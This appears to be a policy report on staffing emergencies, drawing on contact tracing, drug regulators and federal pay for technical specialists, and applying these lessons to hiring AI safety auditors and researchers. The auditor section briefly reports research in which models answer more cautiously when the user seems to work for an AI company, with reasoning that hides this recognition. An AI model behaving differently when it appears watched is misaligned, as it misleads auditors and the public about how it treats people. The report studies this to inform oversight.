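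Recruitment had also slowed earlier in the year. In the summer, Crystal Watson said that tracing seemed to have "stalled" or become less of a priority in many places, according to WHYY's *Coronavirus cases are surging. The contact tracing workforce is not*. She thought this was often understandable, given the number of cases. Melanie Taylor of the CDC later told NPR that health departments had lacked enough staff to investigate cases and trace contacts during the surge, LAist reported.

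The United States was short of contact tracers that winter, but it is less clear that it should have tried to hire enough for the peak. A state that staffed for 5,000 investigations a week would have had very little work for most of its tracers in October.

### Massachusetts and England

Massachusetts announced its contact-tracing programme in early April 2020. It hired the tracers through Partners In Health, a Boston nonprofit with long experience treating infectious disease in poor countries, which could recruit quickly. The tracers worked alongside the state and local health departments, which knew their communities. By June the state had enough tracers for its cases, according to Michigan Public (2020), although falling case numbers will have helped. Massachusetts closed the programme at the end of 2021 and left the work to local health boards.

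In May 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care contracted for 3,000 health professionals and 18,000 call handlers to staff England's central service, NHS Test and Trace. The call handlers were hired through the outsourcing companies Serco and Sitel. The service opened on 28 May. By 17 June the health professionals were spending 4% of their paid time working and the call handlers 1%, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020).

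The department had very little information about how many tracers it would need, and infections fell during the summer. In its first week the whole service reached about 5,900 people who had tested positive, about one for every four contracted tracers. Public Health England's regional teams handled many of the more complicated cases, such as workplace outbreaks. The main mistake was in the call-handler contracts, which fixed the number of staff for the first three months. The department cut the number from 18,000 to 12,000 on 17 August, as soon as the contracts allowed it.

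The department had considered borrowing call handlers from the civil service and decided this was not feasible. The auditors found no sign that it had considered using local councils' staff. A government review of 15 other countries found that none had expanded contact tracing by outsourcing it, and most had built on people who already worked in public health.

Councils began setting up their own schemes in July 2020 to find people the national service could not reach. The councils could use local knowledge and, in several areas, visit people at home, as *A Bayesian multivariate factor analysis model for causal inference* describes. By spring 2021, nearly every council had a scheme.

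Some idle time is unavoidable in an emergency service, and Test and Trace aimed for tracers to be busy half the time. But they were busy only 11% to 49% of the time between November 2020 and May 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021). The share of time they were busy peaked in January, after a very large rise in infections, so England seems to have had plenty of call handlers even when it needed them most. The cost of tracing each contact rose from about £5 in October to £47 in February, according to Byline Times (2021).

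These figures do not prove that local hiring would have worked better, because cases fell in the summer regardless of who employed the tracers. But a council can give idle public health workers other work, whereas a call centre hired for one task has to pay its staff to wait. The reserve of AI specialists proposed by the Institute for Law & AI would have the same problem, and would be much easier to justify if its members had other jobs between emergencies.

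Test and Trace also struggled to replace its own temporary managers. In April 2021 it employed 2,239 consultants, who made up 45% of its central staff. It had planned to cut the number, but had slightly more than in December. It blamed skills shortages in the civil service, low government salaries and uncertainty about its coming merger into a new agency.

### Slow tests and people who did not isolate

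For much of 2020, contact tracers in England were waiting for test results, because they could not call a person's contacts until a laboratory had confirmed the case. In June, 93% of people who took a test in person in the community got their result within 24 hours. When schools and universities reopened in September, demand rose far more than Test and Trace had planned for, and by mid-October the share who got their result in that time had fallen to 14%. Some people looking for a test were told to travel hundreds of miles.

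The delays lasted into 2021, even after laboratories had become much faster. From mid-January to the end of April, the typical time from a person's first symptoms to a tracer reaching one of their contacts ranged from 74 to 97 hours, depending on the week. International evidence suggested it should take no more than 48 to 72 hours.

Many people did not follow the advice once they had it. From May to early November 2020 the service reached 82% of people who tested positive and 66% of the contacts they named. Surveys suggested that somewhere between 10% and 59% of contacts isolated as asked. Taking the highest of these figures:

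*0.82 × 0.66 × 0.59 = 0.32*

At best, about 32% of the contacts of people who tested positive were isolating. Most people with symptoms did not ask for a test. If 40% of infected people took one, about 13% of all infected people's contacts were isolating. If tracers had reached everyone who tested positive and all their contacts, that share would have risen only to 24%. Testing everyone who was infected, with no improvement in tracing, would have raised it to 32%.

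This calculation is rough, because people who agree to a test may also be more willing to isolate. But it shows why hiring more tracers could have only a limited effect. Low-paid workers who lose wages by staying at home may need money more than another call from a tracer.

### Did tracing reduce infections?

Test and Trace estimated from its own model that testing, tracing and isolation together had cut *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 18% to 33% in October 2020. Most of that reduction came from people isolating as soon as they had symptoms, before any tracer called. Test and Trace assumed that nobody would have isolated without the service, which probably makes the estimate too high.

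*Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission*, another British modelling study, found that tracing could reduce *R* by only about 10% to 15%, even with fast tests and good cooperation. That is enough to shrink the epidemic if *R* is 1.1, since a 10% cut brings it just below 1, but not if *R* is 1.5.

Evidence from actual epidemics is harder to interpret, because governments usually expanded tracing at the same time as they closed schools or banned gatherings. In *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, only the modelling studies could examine tracing separately from other measures. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* includes a study of 313 Chinese cities. Cities with stricter tracing had fewer new cases, but they may have been stricter in other ways too.

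Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, a spreadsheet in England ran out of rows, and 15,841 positive cases failed to reach the contact-tracing system on time. The people who had tested positive still received their results, but nobody called to ask about their contacts. Some areas lost many more cases than others, largely by chance, so the error worked somewhat like an experiment. In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared areas whose epidemics had been similar until then. They estimated that, over the following six weeks, cases traced on time were associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths than cases the system had missed.

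This is the best evidence that tracing worked, but the effect looks surprisingly large. If tracing normally cuts transmission by 10% to 15%, a single delay should not have raised later infections so much. The error also hid the outbreak from local officials, who might otherwise have acted sooner, so some of the damage may have come from bad data rather than delayed tracing. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, lists one natural experiment on a tracing failure, presumably this one, and rates it as not suggesting a benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the published result. The review called the British evidence as a whole inconclusive.

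Contact tracing probably reduced infections, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. It needed fast tests and accurate records at least as much as it needed staff.

### Moving reviewers at drug regulators

A drug reviewer has to judge whether a trial was large enough, whether its results are convincing and whether a factory can make the product safely, which nobody can learn to do in six hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore relied mainly on reassigning its own staff. In March 2020 it set up the Coronavirus Treatment Acceleration Program and moved medical and regulatory staff onto teams that dealt only with COVID-19 treatments. The government's personnel office also let federal agencies make temporary appointments for the emergency without the usual competition, but this could not increase the supply of experienced reviewers.

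The vaccine reviews were quick mostly because regulators changed the order of their work. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) examined data on the Pfizer vaccine as they arrived, instead of waiting for a complete application, and authorized it on 2 December 2020. Pfizer also shared results with the FDA before applying there. The FDA did its own analysis of the trial data, held a public meeting of outside advisers, and authorized the vaccine on 11 December, three weeks after Pfizer applied. Reviewers at both agencies worked very long hours for months, which they could not have kept up for several years.

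In March 2020 the FDA postponed most foreign inspections and routine domestic ones, mainly to protect its staff and because of travel restrictions, rather than to free inspectors for other jobs. GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA had still inspected 36% fewer drug factories in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had too few investigators. New investigators need long training before they can inspect a foreign factory alone, and the NRC's inspectors need similarly long training.

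By 2023 the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, had its own backlog, and companies and universities were waiting far too long for permission to start clinical trials. It reassigned staff that summer to clear it. The pandemic was only one cause of the backlog, since the agency had also cut jobs after Brexit ended its income from European work.

An agency that tests AI systems would resemble the drug regulators more than the call centres. In a crisis it could put its best evaluators on one dangerous model within days, but somebody should decide beforehand which of their usual tests can safely be postponed.

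### What remained after the emergency

The US government tried to turn some of the temporary jobs into lasting ones. In May 2021 it announced $7.4 billion to recruit and train public health workers, and in late 2022 CDC awarded more than $3 billion of this to state and local health departments to use over five years. That gave departments time to hire for ordinary public health work as well as COVID-19, but the funding was still temporary.

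Losing experienced staff was a bigger problem than losing contact tracers, most of whom had taken a temporary job. In a 2021 de Beaumont Foundation survey of state and local public health workers, more than half reported at least one symptom of post-traumatic stress, and nearly a third were considering leaving within a year. Stated intentions are a poor guide to departures, but *The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees* (Leider et al., 2023) measured actual departures and found that nearly half of the employees in 2017 had left by 2021. Burnout from the pandemic cannot explain all of these departures, since the period began more than two years before it. Low pay and slow promotion were already driving people away.

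The 2021 funds included about $1 billion over five years for disease intervention specialists, the permanent staff who trace contacts for syphilis and other infections. Congress withdrew the last two years of that money in June 2023 as part of a deal on the federal debt limit, although syphilis cases had recently reached their highest level since 1950. Health departments that had hired people expecting five years of funding had to find other money or let them go.

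In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era health grants, arguing that the emergency was over. Many health departments were by then using the money to track other diseases and modernize their data systems. A federal judge blocked the cancellation in the states that had sued. In April the Department of Health and Human Services began dismissing about 10,000 employees, with planned cuts of about 3,500 at the FDA and 2,400 at CDC. It said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but they depended on colleagues who arranged travel and managed applications, and the FDA had to bring some of the dismissed staff back.

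England dismantled its tracing service faster. Test and Trace became part of the new UK Health Security Agency in October 2021, and routine contact tracing ended in February 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (19 November 2026) found that the country had been unprepared to test and trace on a large scale and had given people too little financial and practical support to isolate, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. The Association of Directors of Public Health, whose members run public health for local councils, welcomed plans for a single UK-wide system. In its response, ADPH (2026) asked for councils to help design the system, for access to postcode-level health data, and for enough money to run the system locally.

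## Government pay for scarce technical specialists

England's Test and Trace programme partly blamed low government salaries for its reliance on consultants. Agencies that need security engineers or AI evaluators often complain about low salaries too. Several have found ways to pay more than the ordinary scale allows, but higher pay has not always attracted enough recruits. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expected to hire about 2,000 cybersecurity specialists through a new, better-paid system and has hired only several hundred since 2021.

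### The pay gap by education and seniority

The Congressional Budget Office analyses spending for Congress. Its *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) compares federal employees' compensation with that of private-sector workers who have similar education, occupations and experience.

| Highest qualification | Federal wages | Federal benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
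| High school or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Some college | +12% | +91% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | −29% | +1% | −22% |

Federal employees with doctorates or professional degrees earned $62.30 an hour, compared with $87.40 for their private-sector counterparts, a difference of about $52,000 over a full-time year. Their benefits did not make up for it. Federal employees with bachelor's degrees earned 5% more than similar private workers between 2011 and 2015 but 10% less by 2022, mainly because lawmakers approved smaller raises than private-sector workers received.

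The government competes best at the bottom of the pay range. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, lower-paid federal employees earned more than their private counterparts, while the highest-paid federal employees earned much less than theirs. Lower-paid employees are not necessarily beginners, but this pattern fits the experience of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recruited beginners easily and lost them as they became more valuable.

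Benefits are also worth less to some people than they cost the government. The biggest difference is in retirement income, most of which an engineer who plans to leave after three years will not receive. CBO cites research suggesting that workers would pay only a small part of the cost of a better pension.

The Federal Salary Council, which advises on federal pay, uses a different method and put the gap at 27.54% as of March 2023, according to FedSmith's *New CBO Report on Total Compensation of Federal Employees* (2024). The council compares similar jobs, whereas CBO compares similar people. CBO suspects that comparing jobs matches federal employees with more experienced private ones, because people are promoted faster in government. But CBO's own estimate cannot account for ability or motivation, and it leaves out stock options, which matter a great deal at AI companies.

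The ordinary federal pay scale is close to market pay for most security staff. The median American information security analyst earned $112,000 in 2022. The scale is much further below what AI specialists can earn. Its maximum was $195,200 in 2025, less than two-fifths of the $503,000 METR was offering at the top of its range in 2026.

### Special rates and the financial regulators

A US government agency that cannot fill jobs in one occupation can request a special rate, a higher pay scale for everyone in that occupation. The Department of Veterans Affairs used one in 2023 to raise its IT specialists' pay by about 17% on average. A special rate is simple to run, but much of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway.

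Congress went further for financial regulators, letting the main banking regulators set their own pay in 1989 and giving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, similar freedom in 2002. About a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. However, congressional auditors reported that attrition among its lawyers, accountants and examiners fell from 15% in 2000 to 9% in 2001, before the new pay scale began. The stock market had slumped, so private firms probably had fewer jobs to offer. A simple comparison of attrition before and after 2002 would therefore overstate the raise's effect.

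Banking regulators can afford higher salaries partly because they charge banks fees. The nuclear regulator also charges reactor owners fees, and an AI regulator could charge AI companies.

### The Cyber Talent Management System

DHS took seven years to build the Cyber Talent Management System (CTMS), which opened in November 2021. It tests what applicants can do instead of relying on their credentials, and at launch it normally capped pay at the vice president's salary, then $255,800. The early figures below come from two Nextgov/FCW articles, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022) and *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). The 2024 figure comes from *Finding 500,000* (Hysen, 2024), testimony by the department's chief information officer. The last row comes from an inspector general's review described in FedAgent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine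 Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

| Date | Hired since the start | What DHS had planned |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | about 4 | 150 offers by the end of September |
| End of September 2022 | 21 | 150 offers |
| April 2023 | about 80 | – |
| May 2024 | 189 | – |
| Inspector general's later review | several hundred | 2,000 hires |

DHS had plenty of applicants. Nearly 25,000 people had applied by May 2024, and the department had made just over 345 offers. Many of the applicants were presumably unsuitable, but DHS had a pool of more than 1,000 people it had already assessed and nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies. Some people in the pool will have taken other jobs or had the wrong specialty. Even so, the department should have been able to hire more than 189 people in two and a half years.

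Hysen admitted that DHS had taken too long to launch the system and had missed its hiring targets, and said security clearances sometimes determined how quickly recruits could start. GAO found that some parts of the department start counting hiring time when they advertise a job and others when applications arrive, so DHS cannot easily find out where it loses the most time. The inspector general also listed private-sector pay as an obstacle to hiring cybersecurity, IT and AI staff across DHS, so higher salaries may still have been necessary, though they were clearly not enough on their own.

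Hysen also reported a two-year retention rate of 94%, compared with 80% in the technology industry. This is weak evidence that the higher pay kept people, because DHS had hired only about four people by August 2022, so hardly anyone could have worked there for two years when Hysen testified in June 2024.

### Retention bonuses at CISA

In 2015 the predecessor of CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, also began paying bonuses to keep employees with rare skills who were likely to leave for private companies. Hansen, a technology reporter, describes two kinds of bonus, one of 10% of salary for whole groups of jobs and one of 20% to 25% for individuals with approved certificates. By December 2025 the scheme covered nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025).

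The DHS inspector general published an audit of the bonuses in September 2025. Smalley reported in *DHS inspector general* that CISA had paid more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024 but had not kept records of who received what. The auditors identified $1.4 million in questionable back pay to 348 people, and found employees without critical skills who received $21,000 to $25,000 a year. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 240 recipients held support-office jobs that the auditors considered not directly related to cybersecurity.

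The published figures are not enough to confirm MeriTalk's report that most of the $138 million had gone to the wrong people. If all 240 support staff had received $25,000 a year for five years, the total would be $30 million, or about a fifth of the money. The real share could be higher or lower, because the auditors could not trace all the payments without CISA's missing records.

Employees disagreed about the audit. One told Cybersecurity Dive that people who write security strategies or explain ransomware to the public need to understand the subject too. Another thought staff with no connection to cybersecurity had abused the scheme. Several said the bonuses were a big part of why they were still at CISA. They had a reason to say so while the scheme was under threat, but losing a 25% bonus means a 20% pay cut.

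A broad bonus can be expensive even when it works. Suppose an agency employs 100 specialists at $150,000 each, and a 10% bonus for everyone cuts departures from 12 a year to seven. The bonus costs $1.5 million, or $300,000 for each person kept. If the agency instead offers a 25% bonus to the ten people most likely to leave, and this persuades four of them to stay, it spends about $94,000 for each person kept. But managers have to guess who would leave, and staff soon learn that they can get a bonus by seeming likely to go.

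CISA decided to end the bonus scheme rather than narrow it. Under a plan seen by Cybersecurity Dive, staff in non-cyber jobs would lose their bonuses in April 2026 and everyone else by the end of September. CISA said it would rely on CTMS instead, but existing employees had to compete for CTMS jobs like any other applicant. More than 70% of the agency's Cybersecurity Division was receiving bonuses, and a source who considered CTMS the better programme doubted that CISA could move so many people in time.

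### Two-year tours

Governments can also ask people to accept lower pay for only a couple of years. The US Digital Service, which Hysen helped to found in 2014, recruited hundreds of technologists for such "tours of duty". DHS copied it in 2024 with an AI Corps of 50 people. More than 6,000 applied, and by June seven had started and 19 were going through the hiring process.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, launched a larger version called Tech Force in December 2025. It offers early-career engineers two years in an agency at advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The first group was supposed to have 1,000 people. By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200, but only ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and 500 by mid-November.

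An Energy Department official complained that onboarding took too long, and another official said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. But once hiring was under way, agencies brought in almost 90 people a month. At that pace, Tech Force would reach 1,000 people around May 2027.

It would then have to replace about 500 people every year, because two-year tours build in annual attrition of around 50%. That turnover is tolerable for engineers who can improve a website within weeks, but it would be a poor fit for a job like nuclear inspection, where many people would leave soon after they qualified. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill introduced in November 2026 would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts.

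### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, pays technical staff much more than ordinary civil servants earn. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. Roughly half of the pay was a technical allowance on top of a normal civil service salary, which let the institute compete for researchers without raising everyone else's pay.

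At $1.30 to the pound, the top figure is about $190,000, close to the American federal limit and far below METR's. The institute has still attracted some senior people, including Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind to lead its research. So some experts will take a large pay cut for work they consider important. But we can't tell from a few prominent recruits how many others turned the institute down. The institute could learn more by recording why candidates rejected its offers.

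### How much pay decides

Exit surveys are an unreliable guide to how much pay matters. Few of the people leaving Hanford in the 1940s cited wages, yet departures rose when Du Pont cut overtime. People may say they left because of a commute or a manager they would have put up with for a higher salary.

Large numbers of applications do not prove that pay is adequate either, since the best candidates may not apply. But the CTMS and Tech Force figures show that agencies could have hired more people at the salaries they already offered by processing applications faster, which points to slow hiring rather than monopsony.

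Job security used to be part of what the government offered in place of money. For a rough estimate of its value, suppose a private employee with a doctorate earns $182,000 and has a 10% chance each year of losing the job and going six months without pay. The expected loss is $9,100 a year. For a federal employee earning $130,000 with a 1% chance of dismissal, it is $650. Security is then worth about $8,450 a year, only about a sixth of the $52,000 difference in wages.

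That estimate is probably too low for someone with a mortgage or a strong dislike of risk. It also leaves out the pension, which is worth much more to someone who can count on staying. Still, it suggests many highly paid specialists worked for the government mainly for other reasons, such as the mission or work that no private company offers.

The cuts of 2025 damaged several of these attractions at once. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, according to Geller's *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (2025). Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported that more than a dozen senior leaders were among those who left and that the agency had paused many of its projects with industry. The retention bonuses were still in place, but they could not stop dismissals and were evidently not enough to keep many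 people who could have stayed.

By September 2026 CISA was trying to rebuild and had about 250 prospective recruits awaiting clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even if all of them start, they will replace only a quarter of the people who left, and not necessarily the most experienced. OPM's guidance to agencies that summer set a goal for at least 33% of outside recruits to be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). Hiring them makes sense for an ageing workforce, but it will not quickly replace senior specialists.

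The newer schemes mostly offer a faster application, a better salary or useful experience, with less promise of a long career, which can put people off. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to shorten the probationary period in its separate personnel system for cyber staff from three years to two, because the longer period can hinder recruitment, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent* (2026). The Pentagon also wanted to protect some employees' right to return to their previous posts, which they could lose by joining the new system.

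An agency that can no longer credibly promise a permanent job could instead guarantee two or three years' salary in the contract and pay the remainder if it ended the job early for lack of money. The guarantee would cost nothing extra unless that happened, and a specialist leaving a secure private job would not have to rely on the next budget.

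## Where the comparison with AI safety research holds and where it fails

The earlier workforces are good precedents for AI safety jobs that are easy to describe, such as protecting a model from theft or checking that a company follows its own safety rules, because employers can recruit quickly for jobs they can describe. They are weaker precedents for open-ended research. An employer will find it much harder to describe in advance the daily work of someone trying to find out how to control a system more capable than its designers.

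### Operational roles and open-ended research

In an operational role, the employer knows the tasks in advance and can test whether someone performs them competently, but in open-ended research, choosing the tasks is part of the job. Researchers call the skill of choosing them well "research taste", and hiring managers told MATS Research in late 2025 that it was essential and very hard to teach.

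| AI safety work | What it involves | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running established tests on new models | Drug reviewers |
| Auditing | Checking a company's safety practices | Nuclear inspectors |
| Security | Protecting models from theft and misuse | Cybersecurity |
| Incident response | Finding out why a model caused harm | The Epidemic Intelligence Service |
| Regulation | Writing and enforcing rules | Nuclear and drug regulators |
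| Open-ended research | Working out how to make advanced systems safe | Early uranium research, in part |

Many jobs combine operational work, such as running an established test, with research, such as designing a test for a danger that nobody has measured. AI companies also employ engineers who build safety ideas into products, for example by making a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding. According to MATS Research, the companies mostly fill these posts from their existing engineers, which is conversion within a single employer.

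The 2025 estimate of 1,100 people in AI safety does not separate operational staff from researchers, but demand for operational skills is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. The board lists only selected vacancies, so this figure does not represent all safety jobs.

### The auditors six companies promised to hire

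In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will also form an internal safety team by then and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

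Part of the auditor's job is operational. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can check whether a company has these controls, keeps records and acts on warnings, much as a nuclear inspector checks a plant's procedures. But to meet the deadline, an auditor may have to start a month before the standards exist.

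Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is also no agreement on what a rigorous audit involves. Unlike a reactor, a model may behave differently depending on who seems to be inspecting it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be, and the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognized the user. An auditor could therefore follow every procedure and still misjudge how a model treats the public.

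The number of auditors needed depends heavily on the missing standard. Suppose a law like the Massachusetts bill applied to six companies, and each needed one compliance audit and three risk evaluations a year. If each of these four jobs took eight people three months, each company would occupy a team of eight all year, and the six would need 48 auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If that meant 25 people per company, the total would be 150.

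Even 150 is a modest number, but the existing organizations are very small. Irwin reported that six METR staff were to get employee-style access for evaluation work. If all six companies wanted six people each, they would need 36 people in total, one more than METR's entire staff in August 2026.

Rules on independence would make recruitment harder. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The letter asks each company to use several evaluation organizations that do no other significant business with it. This protection is sensible, but it would exclude consulting firms that already sell AI companies other services and might be able to expand fastest.

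The companies can meet the 31 December deadline by signing contracts with existing auditors, without adding anyone to the workforce. England signed contracts for 21,000 contact tracers within weeks, but the public could learn very little from that about how many contacts the tracers would reach.

### Whether AI safety is preparadigmatic

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of past achievements that they treat as models for further work. They use it to decide which problems matter, how to attack them and what counts as a solution. A field that does not yet have a paradigm is called preparadigmatic. Its researchers have no agreed problems, methods or standards of success, and rival schools argue over its foundations, as students of light did before Newton.

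There is some evidence that AI safety is still at this stage. When MATS chooses mentors for its fellowship, it deliberately consults people who disagree about which directions in alignment research are promising. A field with an agreed paradigm would have less need for people who create new ones, but most of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected these people, whom it calls "connectors", to become more valuable within two years.

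But the same organizations currently prefer "iterators", who quickly run experiments on established research agendas. Iterating requires some agreement about what counts as an improvement. AI safety papers also appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of fellows who stayed for extra months of research had published something, and that a conference had accepted 57% of that work. Kuhn associated specialist journals and societies with a field's first paradigm, so regular publication is evidence against the label.

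Peer review at machine learning conferences is a limited test of AI safety research, because reviewers mostly apply the standards of machine learning. They can judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a method beat the alternatives, but they do not have to judge whether the method would help control a system much more capable than today's.

Researchers within an area such as interpretability often agree on what a good experiment looks like, but researchers across the field don't agree that success in every area would together make highly capable AI safe. "Pre-paradigmatic" therefore describes the field as a whole better than it describes most of the jobs in it. A manager can train someone to work on an existing agenda but can't promise that the agenda will still matter in five years. Having a paradigm would not remove that risk, since physicists had one in 1970 and still trained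 far too many particle physicists.

Advocates of growth can reply that a field that doesn't know what will work should try many approaches, which takes people. This is a good argument for recruiting people who can start new lines of research, but a weaker one for training thousands to extend existing lines.

### No task list, so no headcount target

Any target for the number of alignment researchers is close to a guess, because nobody has a good measure of the work to be done. Cybersecurity had the same problem, as ISC2's estimates showed. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration measures its workload by counting flights, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed the tasks in a licence review.

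Even the field's recent growth rate is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year, but it assumed that each organization had always been its present size. The estimate therefore leaves out hiring after an organization's founding and is probably too low. The author's totals, 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of 40% a year, but this is probably too high because the later count included more organizations. The field would double in a little under four years at 21% and in about two at 40%.

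A reader noticed that the author had revised the figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true number of technical staff might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count of 600, which would make it 900 to 1,200. The author replied that part of the revision came from a change in the model.

A funder can decide whether one more researcher is worth paying for without a national target, by asking what that person would work on and comparing that work with other uses of the money. Boyd Kane has proposed offering bounties for research, which would let people contribute without winning a fellowship place. Bounties should work well for problems that someone can specify, such as breaking a proposed safeguard, but they are less suitable for work that starts with finding the right problem.

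### No exam that certifies a researcher

Air traffic controllers qualify by directing real aircraft under supervision, and the FBI's linguists had to pass a language test. Alignment researchers have no equivalent requirement, and MATS's admissions records help show why.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 programme. Some 600 passed two rounds of screening and could apply to particular research groups, and MATS made offers to about 120, or 5.5% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%, though the figures behind that claim were unpublished.

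MATS (2026) compared earlier fellows' applications with their mentors' ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but they had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of fellows' work. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the available application data combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive groups of fellows.

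These results probably make selection look worse than it is. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and a test that separates good programmers from bad ones may not separate good ones from each other. Each group also had only 55 to 67 fellows. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but fellows who scored well on one usually scored well on all of them, so the ratings may reflect little more than a general impression.

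MATS also has a test of research taste, which about 394 of the 600 applicants took, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Applicants received grades from "below expectations" to "exceeds expectations", and some were flagged for misusing AI tools. The test helps research groups choose fellows, but it does not certify that anyone can do research unsupervised.

Entry tests predict success poorly in operational jobs too. Candidates with perfect scores on the FAA's aptitude test were only slightly more likely than lower scorers to succeed. The FAA's advantage comes at the end of training, when it can find out whether someone can do the job. The Epidemic Intelligence Service has no such certification. It instead requires its officers to complete real investigations and papers under supervision, and AI safety can copy this.

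Employers disagree about how long such a trial should last. Some told MATS Research that three-month fellowships were too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people. Both could be right for different jobs. Four weeks is probably enough to test an engineer, as Schons and colleagues' three-day trial of consulting firms suggests, but a researcher may not finish a single project even in three months.

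### Where fellows go afterwards

The usual claim that about 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety is based mainly on surveys of former MATS fellows, who attended one of the most selective programmes.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment or similar research, but only 46% of alumni responded. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are more likely to reply to a survey, so 78% is probably too high an estimate for all alumni.

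The *Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of its fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were pursuing independent research, which may mean a short grant rather than a lasting post. These fellows had done well enough to stay on after the main programme, so they are unrepresentative of fellows in general.

MATS got even higher figures in a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, but they are hard to interpret. Its table of results implies that about 95% of the alumni it covers had worked for an AI safety organization and about 81% for a leading AI company, so either most of them counted in both groups or the table contains an error. The accompanying text gives 50 to 80% or more for AI safety organizations.

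None of these surveys shows how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may help one person get a job ahead of an equally good applicant, which adds nothing to the field. MATS could learn more by following the roughly 63 people on its 2026 waiting list and comparing them with fellows who narrowly received offers.

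The surveys also come from years when there were far fewer fellows, so they can't show whether the 2,000 or more who finish in 2026 will find jobs. The experience of beginners in cybersecurity suggests that these fellows can't rely on reports of a shortage.

### A few people may do most of the valuable work

Each additional contact tracer can make about as many calls as the last, but research output varies much more from person to person. A commenter on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* thought it plausible that one to five of the fellows accounted for most of the programme's impact. That was a guess, made before anyone could see how the fellows' careers turned out, but 80,000 Hours also argues in its guide that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers.

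RAND found something similar in cybersecurity, where employers struggled most to hire the top 1 to 5% of specialists. The Manhattan Project also depended on fairly few leading scientists. Vannevar Bush and his colleagues could identify these scientists by their existing reputations.

If output is this concentrated, doubling the number of researchers may produce much less than twice the progress. Expansion could even do harm if the best researchers spend their time supervising the rest.

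The best reply is that nobody can pick out the most productive beginners in advance. Suppose applicants' ability and application scores are both normally distributed, and scores explain 25% of the variation in ability. A fellowship that admits the top 5% by score would then admit only about three in ten of the most able 2% of applicants. If scores explained about half of the variation, it would still miss nearly half of them.

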